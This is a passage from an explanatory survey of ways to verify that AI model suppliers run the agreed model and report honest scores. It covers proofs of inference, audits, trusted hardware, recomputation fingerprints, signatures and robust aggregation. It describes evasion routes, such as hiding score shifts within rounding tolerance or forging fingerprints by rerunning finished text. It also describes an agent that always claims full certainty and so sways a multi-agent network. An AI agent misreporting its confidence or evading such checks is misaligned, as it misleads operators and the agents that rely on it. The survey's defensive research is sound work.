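Softmax isn't always the most demanding part to prove, however. Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that the most demanding part changed with the system and the length of the text. The supplier also has to commit to the computation's intermediate results, which for Sable come to about 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens. AI chips are poorly suited to this work because they are fastest at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic with large integers.

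### From SafetyNets to a model with 400 billion parameters

The first systems of this kind handled far smaller networks. SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied sumcheck to small image and speech classifiers. It avoided the difficulty with non-linear steps by using networks whose non-linear step was squaring, which is just a multiplication. In 2021, zkCNN extended sumcheck to convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images. In 2024, zkLLM reached language models with up to 13 billion parameters, using lookup tables for the non-linear steps. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worked on speeding up such proofs for GPT-2, a much smaller model.

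The speeds below come from the systems' developers, who used different hardware, text lengths and levels of precision, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 1.5 | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 1.4 | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | One H100 GPU |
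| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 | One H100 GPU |

The figure for Attestable, a start-up, deserves the least weight. Xia and colleagues note that it comes from a company blog post without peer review, and Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code. Sable's code is public. Sable took 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens, at a cost Solberg puts at 6.4 cents, and one processor core checked the proof in 19 seconds.

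FlashProve handles by far the largest model, although that model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the supplier spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. The operator downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, then a proof of about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request, and takes about 17 seconds to check each proof. According to Anthropic, an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

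FlashProve proves less than the headline figures suggest. Solberg points out that, by default, a proof covers only one token, showing that it had the highest score after the given text. An optional setting covers every token in a reply but uses a looser test. The developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. According to Ticong, Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

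Proofs also still take far more computation than the work they certify. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing. The operator's work also grows with the number of suppliers. If a router asked ten suppliers for a score with a proof of FlashProve's size, it would have to download nearly 190 MB and spend almost three minutes checking before it could start the task. An operator could accept that for an occasional important decision, but hardly for every message between agents.

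Proofs for smaller modules take less time, but the time does not fall in proportion to size. In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests, the proof for 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds with 13 billion parameters and 15.7 seconds with 0.125 billion, so a model about a hundred times smaller was only about eight times faster to prove.

Another way to reduce proving time is to prove only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to every intermediate value and then reveals the values along a sampled path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a pass through a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the same comparison. The operator is less certain of the result, because the check covers only the sampled path. The supplier also has to reveal the weights on that path, which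 weakens the main argument for the first view.

### IMMACULATE and random audits

A supplier can also save money by proving only a random sample of its answers in full. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) presents an auditing system built on this idea. The system is designed to catch suppliers who cheat for profit by running a smaller model, using lower numerical precision than advertised, or billing for tokens they never generated. Such gains add up only over many requests, so Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest supplier cheats on at least 10% of them.

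The supplier first publishes a hash of a full-precision reference model, then serves users as usual in floating-point arithmetic. Whenever the model makes a discrete choice, such as picking a token or an expert, the supplier logs the logits behind the choice. It sends the user a commitment to this log with the answer. The log takes about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models, and the supplier can delete it after a set time if nobody requests an audit.

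An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, and then asks for proof. The supplier has to rerun the request on the reference model, forcing every token choice to match the log. Otherwise a tiny rounding difference could change one token and then the text after it, and the auditor could no longer compare the two runs. The proof shows how far the logged logits are from the reference model's, and that the answer and the reported token count follow from the logged choices.

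The system therefore doesn't need exact arithmetic during normal service. It measures the distance between the two sets of logits by the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in its usual 16-bit format, this distance was above 0.1 for 0.017% of choices. That rose to 1.7% when the server used an 8-bit format, and to 11% when it ran the eight-billion-parameter model instead.

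The auditor flags an answer if too many of its distances exceed a limit. In tests on four models and three sets of questions, the system flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of the answers computed in the 8-bit format and between 42% and 99% of those from a smaller model. It flagged no honest answers. Since the tests covered only a few thousand requests, Guo and colleagues used a statistical model of rare events to estimate the false alarm rate at below one in 100,000.

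Even a low detection rate is enough to catch a cheating supplier if the auditor asks often. The last column below assumes that a supplier cheats on 10% of its answers and that one flag exposes it.

| What the supplier does | Chance of flagging one dishonest answer | Audits for a 95% chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the 8-bit format, hardest case | 1.3% | About 2,300 |
| Uses the 8-bit format, easiest case | 10.3% | About 290 |
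| Runs a smaller model, hardest case | 42% | About 70 |
| Runs a smaller model, easiest case | 99% | About 29 |

To avoid accusing an honest supplier, Guo and colleagues suggest running about 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flags. An honest supplier would exceed that limit on fewer than one day in ten million. A supplier who cheats on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of exceeding it each day, even if each audit of a dishonest answer had only a 1% chance of detecting it. If the days are independent, the cheating supplier's chance of staying within the limit for a whole month is about two in 100,000.

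Logging reduced the servers' throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Audits took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU, but they add less than 1% to the total running time when fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited. In the experiments, the "proof" was a rerun inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel as well as the mathematics.

IMMACULATE is better suited to detecting cheaper substitute models than false scores. A supplier may need only one false score to win a valuable contract or steer a decision. If the supplier runs a smaller model for one request in 10,000, the auditor would need about 71,000 audits to have a 95% chance of flagging the substitution, even at a detection rate of 42%.

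The test also measures the share of unusual distances in an answer, so it could miss one altered log-probability in a long answer. To save space, the supplier may log only the highest-scoring candidates, usually about 20, without their scores. An operator who relies on log-probabilities would need the reported values logged too, and a test that compares them one by one.

Guo and colleagues consider a supplier who invents the logged logits. They argue that the supplier gains nothing, because if it could compute more accurate logits, it could use the same computation to give better answers. This argument works for a supplier who wants the best quality for a fixed budget, but it doesn't cover one who already runs the right model and reports a higher confidence to get more work.

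### Hardware attestation

An operator can avoid most of the computation that a proof requires by trusting a chip. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including software that the owner controls. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code and settings and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

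The operator checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hash matches the agreed program, and that the statement is not a copy of an old one. To trust a score, the operator also needs the program to check the hash of the weights when it loads them and to sign each score together with the request that produced it. A supplier who altered a score afterwards would invalidate the signature.

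The protected area has to include the whole computation. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* that attestation shows which code and configuration run inside the protected module, but not whether a GPU outside it multiplied the numbers correctly. Large models therefore need GPUs that have their own protected mode.

Nvidia's H100 has a confidential-computing mode, and Guo and colleagues cite a measured overhead of about 20%. A computation that takes ten seconds would take about twelve, while a proof at Sable's or FlashProve's rates would add between seven and sixteen minutes. However, they point out that only certain Nvidia chips support this mode. Suppliers who use other AI chips, such as Google's or Amazon's, would face costly redesigns.

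The operator must then trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who wrote the protected software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers security features built into chips for a harder case, in which rival states check each other's AI work. It concludes that these features could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But it also lists unsolved problems, including chip suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and says some existing chips may need replacing.

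In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware, including one called TEE.fail. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access. This leaves a serious gap for an operator, because the supplier may own the machine and keep it in its own building. Attestation gives stronger evidence when the machine is in the data centre of a third party with nothing to gain from the score, but the operator still has to trust that company's staff.

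### Which false scores a proof rules out

Proofs and attestation address two of the four ways a score can be false: the altered report and the substituted model. A supplier who raises a confidence score from 0.6 to 0.99 can't produce a valid proof for the new number, because the committed model didn't compute it. A substituted model fails the check because its weights don't match the commitment.

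This protection works only if the statement includes the score itself and the exact input that the operator sent. Otherwise, the supplier could attach a valid proof about something else. The operator also needs a reason to accept the committed model. If the weights are public, the operator can compute the commitment and check that it matches. If they are private, an independent evaluator can test the model and publish its results with the commitment. A quality figure of the kind Mittal proposes would then stop applying as soon as the commitment changed.

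Neither method helps against a built-in misreport or a strategic report, because in both cases the agreed module itself produces the false number. A proof of inference would add nothing in FlexOlmo, because the operator already runs every expert. The open question there is how each contributor derived its router embedding.

Proofs of training address part of this. VeriLoRA, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, proves individual fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps at the faster rate would take a contributor about 34 hours. The operator would then know that the contributor had followed the agreed procedure, but the contributor would still have chosen the data.

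## Second view: recompute samples and compare

The second view is that an operator can rerun a small share of the requests on the agreed model and compare the results with the supplier's, instead of relying on proofs. A proof takes far more computation than the answer it covers, but a rerun takes less, because a model generates text one token at a time, whereas a checker who already has the text can feed it in all at once. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the checker's speed at three to five times that of generation, so rerunning 1% of a supplier's output adds only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computation. Guo and colleagues also audit samples, but they ask for a proof of each one.

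Sampling works best against faults that affect many of a supplier's answers, such as a software bug or a cheaper model used to save money. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped it from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. They also cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, which found that the model's tool use at some companies was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. A small sample would reveal faults like these, but it would almost certainly miss one false score in a million.

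### Why two honest runs give different numbers

The main obstacle is that two honest runs of the same model rarely produce identical numbers, because rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ evaluates to 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) evaluates to 0.1.

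At every step, a language model adds up thousands of products in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines that the changing number of requests is the main reason public services give different answers to the same question. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

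The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same input 1,000 times, always took the most likely token, and got 80 different texts.

Engineers can remove much of this variation on a single type of chip by fixing the order of the sums. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results down to the last bit with software that imitates several models of Nvidia GPU. The method doesn't slow the supplier's service, but the checker needs precise information about how the supplier ran the request.

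### What a supplier can hide in the tolerance

A checker who can't reproduce a number exactly has to accept a range of values, and a supplier can report any number within it. Suppose honest runs differ by up to 0.02 in the log-probability of a token, and the checker accepts any difference up to that size. A supplier can then add 0.02 to every token's log-probability. Over an answer of 500 tokens, the total rises by 10, which makes the answer look about 22,000 times as probable. That could easily decide the outcome in a system that favours the model with the highest log-probability.

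The checker can prevent this by testing the total as well as the individual values. Genuine rounding errors raise a score about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel. If the errors are independent, a total over 500 tokens would typically be off by less than 0.5. The supplier can still shift a single score by 0.02, but this matters only when two candidates are nearly tied.

Like a proof, a rerun can reveal altered reports and substituted models but not a built-in misreport.

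### TOPLOC and the largest activations

One way to make a tolerance harder to exploit is to compare many internal numbers at once. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use activations, the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. Storing all the activations of the last hidden layer would take 8,192 bytes per token for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, so the supplier sends a compressed fingerprint instead:

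1. After every 32 tokens, the supplier takes the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. It treats the position and value of each activation as a point and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. It sends the polynomial's coefficients, which take up 258 bytes together with a number needed for decoding.
3. The checker runs the agreed model on the prompt and the answer, finds its own 128 largest activations, and uses the polynomial to look up the supplier's value at each position.
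4. The checker compares the two values in each pair. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The checker counts how many exponents differ and measures the gap between the mantissas wherever the exponents match.
5. The supplier fails if more than 38 exponents differ, if the average mantissa gap is above 10, or if the median gap is above 8. In the usual 16-bit format, a mantissa ranges from 0 to 127.

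Ong and colleagues tried this with different GPUs and software, and no honest run had more than 28 differing exponents. When the supplier used a different model, at least 125 differed. When it secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even when the instruction was just a short one to praise tacos. The test therefore made no errors. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the error figures, so the gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence for the method than the lack of errors.

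The method also takes little time and storage. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the fingerprint took the supplier 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

Recomputing samples is less reliable for detecting small changes to the model. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits).

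A valid fingerprint also doesn't prove that the agreed model wrote the text. A supplier could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the agreed model, and send the fingerprint from that run.

For an operator who relies on log-probabilities, the rerun is more useful than the fingerprint. The checker can compute the log-probabilities from the last hidden layer with a fixed calculation and compare them with the reported ones. It has to make this comparison even when the fingerprint matches, because a supplier can send a genuine fingerprint with an altered score. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar method called LOGIC, in which the supplier sends the 20 highest log-probabilities at sampled positions and the checker recomputes them.

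### DiFR and the shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR, a test that uses the text itself as evidence. A language model usually picks each token at random, favoring more likely tokens. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the supplier and the checker use the same seed, the checker can predict nearly every token.

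A common way to pick a token is to add a random number to each candidate's logit and take the highest total. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so an honest supplier should return "no". If it returns "yes", the checker records a gap of 0.3. The gap is zero when the checker and the supplier agree, as they did on more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. The checker caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and flags the supplier if the average is above a limit based on honest runs.

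The experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens for each configuration. Some configurations were honest but ran on different hardware, while others changed a single setting. The table gives the results for the hardest model to check, a Qwen3 mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters. Its figures measure how well the test separated dishonest batches from honest ones while flagging fewer than 1% of the honest ones. A figure of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

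| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Karvonen and colleagues also report a figure above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights with 300 tokens, but that figure includes settings that would flag many honest suppliers. The attention cache stores results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The test missed the small change in temperature, which controls how random the token choices are, because honest runs on different GPUs already varied too much. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

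Averaging can also hide a rare fault. In another test, a simulated bug made the model choose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. The average gap didn't reveal the bug in the Qwen3 model, but a measure that counted only the largest gaps separated the batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A checker looking for occasional false scores should therefore use both measures.

Sharing a seed leaves a supplier much less freedom. Without one, the checker can only test whether the tokens are about as probable as they should be on average. A supplier with a 4-bit model can pass that test by adjusting the temperature until the average matches. In the experiments, this adjustment made the test little better than chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still worked well.

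Token-DiFR can also check confidences that a model states in its answer. If the model writes 6 out of 10 and the supplier changes the 6 to a 9, the changed token probably won't match the checker's prediction. However, a single mismatch is weak evidence, because in the tests with Llama, about one honest token in 2,000 was either not among the checker's candidates or had a gap of about 1.9 or more. If the supplier sends the confidence as a separate number instead, the checker has to recompute that number.

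At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the checker doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting in November 2025 to test about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies that served the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the number formats they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A mismatch therefore shows that the supplier's set-up differs from the checker's, but the reason may be harmless. A match at temperature zero also does little to rule out cheating at other temperatures.

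A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, but needs 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit weights perfectly with four tokens on the Qwen3 mixture of experts. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't show which model wrote the text. But a supplier can't save money by using another model to write it, since it must still run the agreed model to produce a valid fingerprint.

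Token-DiFR costs the supplier nothing, and at a few dollars per million tokens, a check of 10,000 tokens costs the operator a few cents. The operator needs the model's weights, so it can use the method on open models but not on a supplier's private one. For private models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the client rerun selected parts of the computation inside a trusted execution environment and compare the results with the supplier's records, allowing for rounding. The client has to trust the hardware, as with attestation.

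### The ellipse signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a check that needs neither a rerun nor the full weights. The check uses a geometric property of nearly all current language models. Near the end of the computation, the model rescales its internal representation of the text to a fixed length, so every possible representation lies on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Each model has its own ellipse, on which its logits always lie.

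Suppose a representation has two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, which give it a length of 1. The last layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, producing 1.8 and 1.6. A checker who knows the layer can divide by 3 and 2 and confirm that the length is 1. If someone raises the 1.8 to 2.4, the checker gets 0.8 and 0.8, whose length is about 1.13, and knows that the reported numbers are false. To apply this to log-probabilities, the checker first subtracts their average, which removes the constant offset between them and the logits.

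Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on four open models. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. The method even distinguished a finished model from a version saved shortly before the end of its training.

To forge the signature without the model's parameters, a forger has to collect enough outputs to work out the ellipse, and the number needed grows with the square of the representation's size. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the outputs would cost about $1,000 for the small model babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they would cost more than $16 million. Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimate that fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years for a model of that size, but they haven't proved that no faster method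 exists.

This difficulty doesn't stop a supplier that owns the model, because the supplier already knows the ellipse. It could choose any point on the sphere and calculate log-probabilities that pass the check. It could also run the model on an easier question and report the scores from that run. The signature is therefore more useful against a reseller that doesn't have the weights and either changes the scores or secretly uses another model.

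Even a reseller can combine genuine outputs from different requests into a new sequence, since each output passes the check on its own. Finlayson and colleagues suggest looking for this by reconstructing the preceding text from the log-probabilities, which contain a lot of information about it.

The checker also has to have the last layer's parameters and keep them secret, because anyone who knows them can forge the signature. Finlayson and colleagues suggest giving the parameters to a trusted third party. The check uses log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers per token, and few suppliers provide close to that many.

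### What text and log-probabilities reveal

An operator with neither the weights nor a secret can still compare a supplier's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to do this and found that methods based on text often failed:

- Text classifiers could distinguish different models about 98% of the time in earlier research. When Cai and colleagues asked them to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, they were right only 49% to 52% of the time.
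- Asking a model about its size or number format produced reliable answers in fewer than 5% of cases.
- Benchmarks barely separated the versions. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of two sets of answers, called model equality testing, had some success with larger models. But if the supplier used the 8-bit version for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest supplier.
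- Exact comparison flagged everyone. Over 100 questions, no service's answer fully matched a local run, even though the models always took the most likely token.

Log-probabilities were the strongest software signal because even quantization changes them. Cai and colleagues still considered them insufficient because the values also varied with hardware and software. In March 2025, four of the 11 suppliers they examined returned no log-probabilities, and none returned more than 20 per token. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably audit a determined supplier, and they recommended trusted hardware.

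Later research has weakened that conclusion. Token-DiFR detects the kind of quantization that the text classifiers missed, because the shared seed makes individual tokens informative. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that log-probabilities can be useful despite the noise. Requesting a single token many times and averaging its log-probabilities is enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But this method only detects changes over time, so it wouldn't reveal a supplier that used the wrong model from the start.

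Methods that need only a service's responses have improved too. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that models choose for a task instead of the text they write, and it distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs tested.

Quantization remains hard to detect from text, especially in small models. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier separated the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from its 4-bit and 8-bit versions almost perfectly, but it did no better than guessing on the 8-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues' classifiers had failed on the larger model as well, although they used different texts.

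### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, showed that even one-word answers can help identify a model, because language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

The test works in four steps:

1. The checker asks a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own service, simple questions about random numbers, colours, animals and cities. The full set has ten questions in four languages, or 40 combinations.
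2. It repeats each question 15 to 30 times and records how often each answer appears.
3. It asks the supplier the same questions and measures the distance between the two sets of frequencies. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.
4. It averages the distances and rejects the supplier's claim if the average is above a limit.

Bruckner collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers. The study cost less than $35. With all 40 combinations, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of honest claims and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones. With 16 combinations and 15 repetitions of each, or 240 requests, the error rate was 9.5%.

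These error rates are too high to justify accusing a supplier. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 services use the wrong model. The full test would flag about 46 of them, along with 69 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 40% of the flags would be correct. The test is better suited to choosing which suppliers to check more intensively. The false claims in the study involved different models, so the 7.3% doesn't show how well the test detects a quantized version of the right one.

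The choice of trusted copy matters too. In ten of 34 pairs of suppliers claiming to serve the same model, the two suppliers' answers differed at least as much as those of some pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that updates or permitted quantization could explain such differences.

Bruckner considers three classes of adversary. An oblivious supplier substitutes a model without inspecting the requests, and the test is designed mainly to catch this. A filtering supplier recognises the published questions and sends them to the right model. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit but hasn't yet tested whether this changes the fingerprint. An emulating supplier imitates the agreed model's answers to all such questions, which Bruckner argues is practically the same as running that model. This argument doesn't cover a supplier that runs the agreed model but alters its scores,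 because the one-word answers would be genuine.

To catch altered scores, an operator therefore needs a method that examines the scores themselves, like the methods in the first and fifth rows of the table.

| Method | What the checker must hold | What it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing log-probabilities | The weights | Altered log-probabilities outside the tolerance, and many substituted models | One pass through the model for each sampled answer |
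| TOPLOC | The weights | Different models and added instructions, but not reliably 8-bit versions | 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token for the supplier; 81 ms per check for a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, and the seed unless the temperature is zero | 4-bit weights within about 1,000 tokens and an 8-bit cache within about 10,000 | Nothing for the supplier; a few cents per 10,000 tokens for the checker |
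| Activation-DiFR | The weights | 4-bit weights within about four tokens | A small fingerprint from the supplier and one pass through the model for the checker |
| Ellipse signature | The last layer's parameters, kept secret | Substituted models and altered log-probabilities, unless the supplier knows the parameters | No rerun, but the supplier must return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
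| One-word answers | A trusted reference service | Substituted models, with error rates of 7.3% to 9.5% | 240 one-token requests for the smaller test, costing at most a few cents |

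## Third view: score the output yourself and limit what a report can do

On the third view, the operator scores each module's output itself, or has another module do so, so that a module's false report about its own output can't mislead the system. When the operator has to use reported scores, it combines them using a rule that limits how much any one report can change the result.

This view is strongest when the agreed model itself produces the false number, because proofs and reruns fail there. An operator who ignores the number doesn't need the weights or the supplier's cooperation, and doesn't need to know whether the supplier altered the number, ran a substitute, built the falsehood into the weights or had a reason to exaggerate. But the operator still needs a score, and the system can be no better than the operator's own scoring.

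### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, apply this idea to networks of language-model agents that answer the same question and learn from each other's answers. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours in the network.
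3. Each agent scores the answers it receives. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently, compare the results and return a single number, from 0 for clearly incorrect to 1 for clearly correct. If the reply contains no usable number, the score is 0.5.
4. The agent looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and drops the worst of them, up to a limit F. This limit is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the designer expects any reliable agent to have.
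5. The agent reads the remaining answers, together with the scores it gave them, and revises its own. It may also keep its own answer.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, which was six in the experiments.

Suppose an agent gives its own answer a score of 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If F is 3, the agent drops the three lowest-scoring answers. It keeps the answer that scored 0.7, even though its own scored higher. If the neighbour with the lowest score claims to be completely certain, the claim has no effect.

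If a reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, the filter guarantees that every answer the agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from the reliable agents, including its own. Any answers below that level come from unreliable neighbours, so there are at most F of them, and the agent drops them all. But the guarantee is based on the agent's own scores, so a wrong answer that the agent scores highly will pass the filter.

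### A test with an agent that always claims certainty

Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, which relies on reported confidences and comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In CP-WBFT, an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour reports a higher confidence. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so an answer from one agent that reports 1.0 beats an answer from six agents that report 0.95. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

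Zheng and colleagues reported final accuracy as high as 100% in some networks where six of the seven agents were "Byzantine". However, they simulated the Byzantine agents with weaker models and used only ten problems per task, chosen so that the stronger model would do better. This tests whether confidence can separate good answers from bad ones, but not whether the method withstands forged confidence scores. The best results also came from a classifier that estimates confidence from a model's internal activations. An operator who has the model's weights could run that classifier itself instead of relying on a reported score.

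In most of Lee and colleagues' tests, the network had four strong agents, two weak ones and one dishonest one. The dishonest agent sent answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions and always reported a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the agents' average accuracy before and after they communicated, in networks where every agent could reach every other.

| Test | Self-reported confidence (CP-WBFT) | Receiver-side scoring (Self-Anchored Consensus) |
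|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH-500, full set, small open models | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks, full sets, small open models | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
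| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition, three dishonest agents | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

The first two averages include the dishonest agent, whose answers were always wrong, so they could not have exceeded 85.7%. On the commonsense questions, the six honest agents, which were GPT-5 and GPT-4o, were right about 80% of the time before they communicated and only 17% afterwards. A single agent that was always wrong was enough to cause this drop in much better models.

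The first two tests are small because repeated calls to commercial models are expensive, so Lee and colleagues used samples. With 30 questions, one question changes a group's majority result by 3.3 points. The differences between network layouts therefore mean little, but a fall of 55 points is far too large to be chance. In the larger tests on open models, the self-reported method lost 11 to 12 points in fully connected networks, so the fall on the 30 questions is not typical.

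The comparison is also weaker evidence about self-reported confidence in general than it appears from the table, because CP-WBFT averages the confidences of an answer's supporters, which makes it unusually easy to exploit. Adding the confidences up, as ReConcile does, would have given the dishonest agent much less power.

On HMMT-25, a majority vote without any communication would have beaten both methods. Four of the seven agents were honest. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and solved every problem before they communicated, so a vote on all seven agents' first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of receiver-side scoring, the honest agents were right 93% of the time. Self-Anchored Consensus limited the harm from communicating with dishonest agents, but in this test the honest agents had nothing to learn from the others.

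The dishonest agent was also fairly easy to spot, since it gave answers to other questions. An agent that made a plausible mistake in an otherwise sound solution would be harder to filter out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of dishonest behaviour.

### Medians, trimmed means and capped confidences

An operator that can't score the outputs itself can still limit the influence of each report. The median does this when the modules all estimate the same thing. A common alternative is the trimmed mean, which drops the F highest and F lowest reports and averages the rest. Self-Anchored Consensus adapts a filter of this type from older research on networks of machines, but drops only low scores, because a high score from the agent's own evaluation isn't suspicious.

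Suppose again that four honest modules report 2, 3, 2 and 3, and a fifth reports 490. With F set to 1, the operator drops the 490 and one of the 2s, and the remaining three average 2.67. If the fifth module reported −490 instead, the average would be 2.33. The trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest reports whenever no more than F reports are false, because any false report outside that range is among the F highest or F lowest, which the operator drops.

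A dishonest module can still push the result within that range. If the fifth module reports 3, the trimmed mean is again 2.67, so a report that looks honest has the same effect as a report of 490. The push is small in one decision but could add up if the module always pushes in the same direction. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that known attacks defeat robust rules for combining updates in distributed learning.

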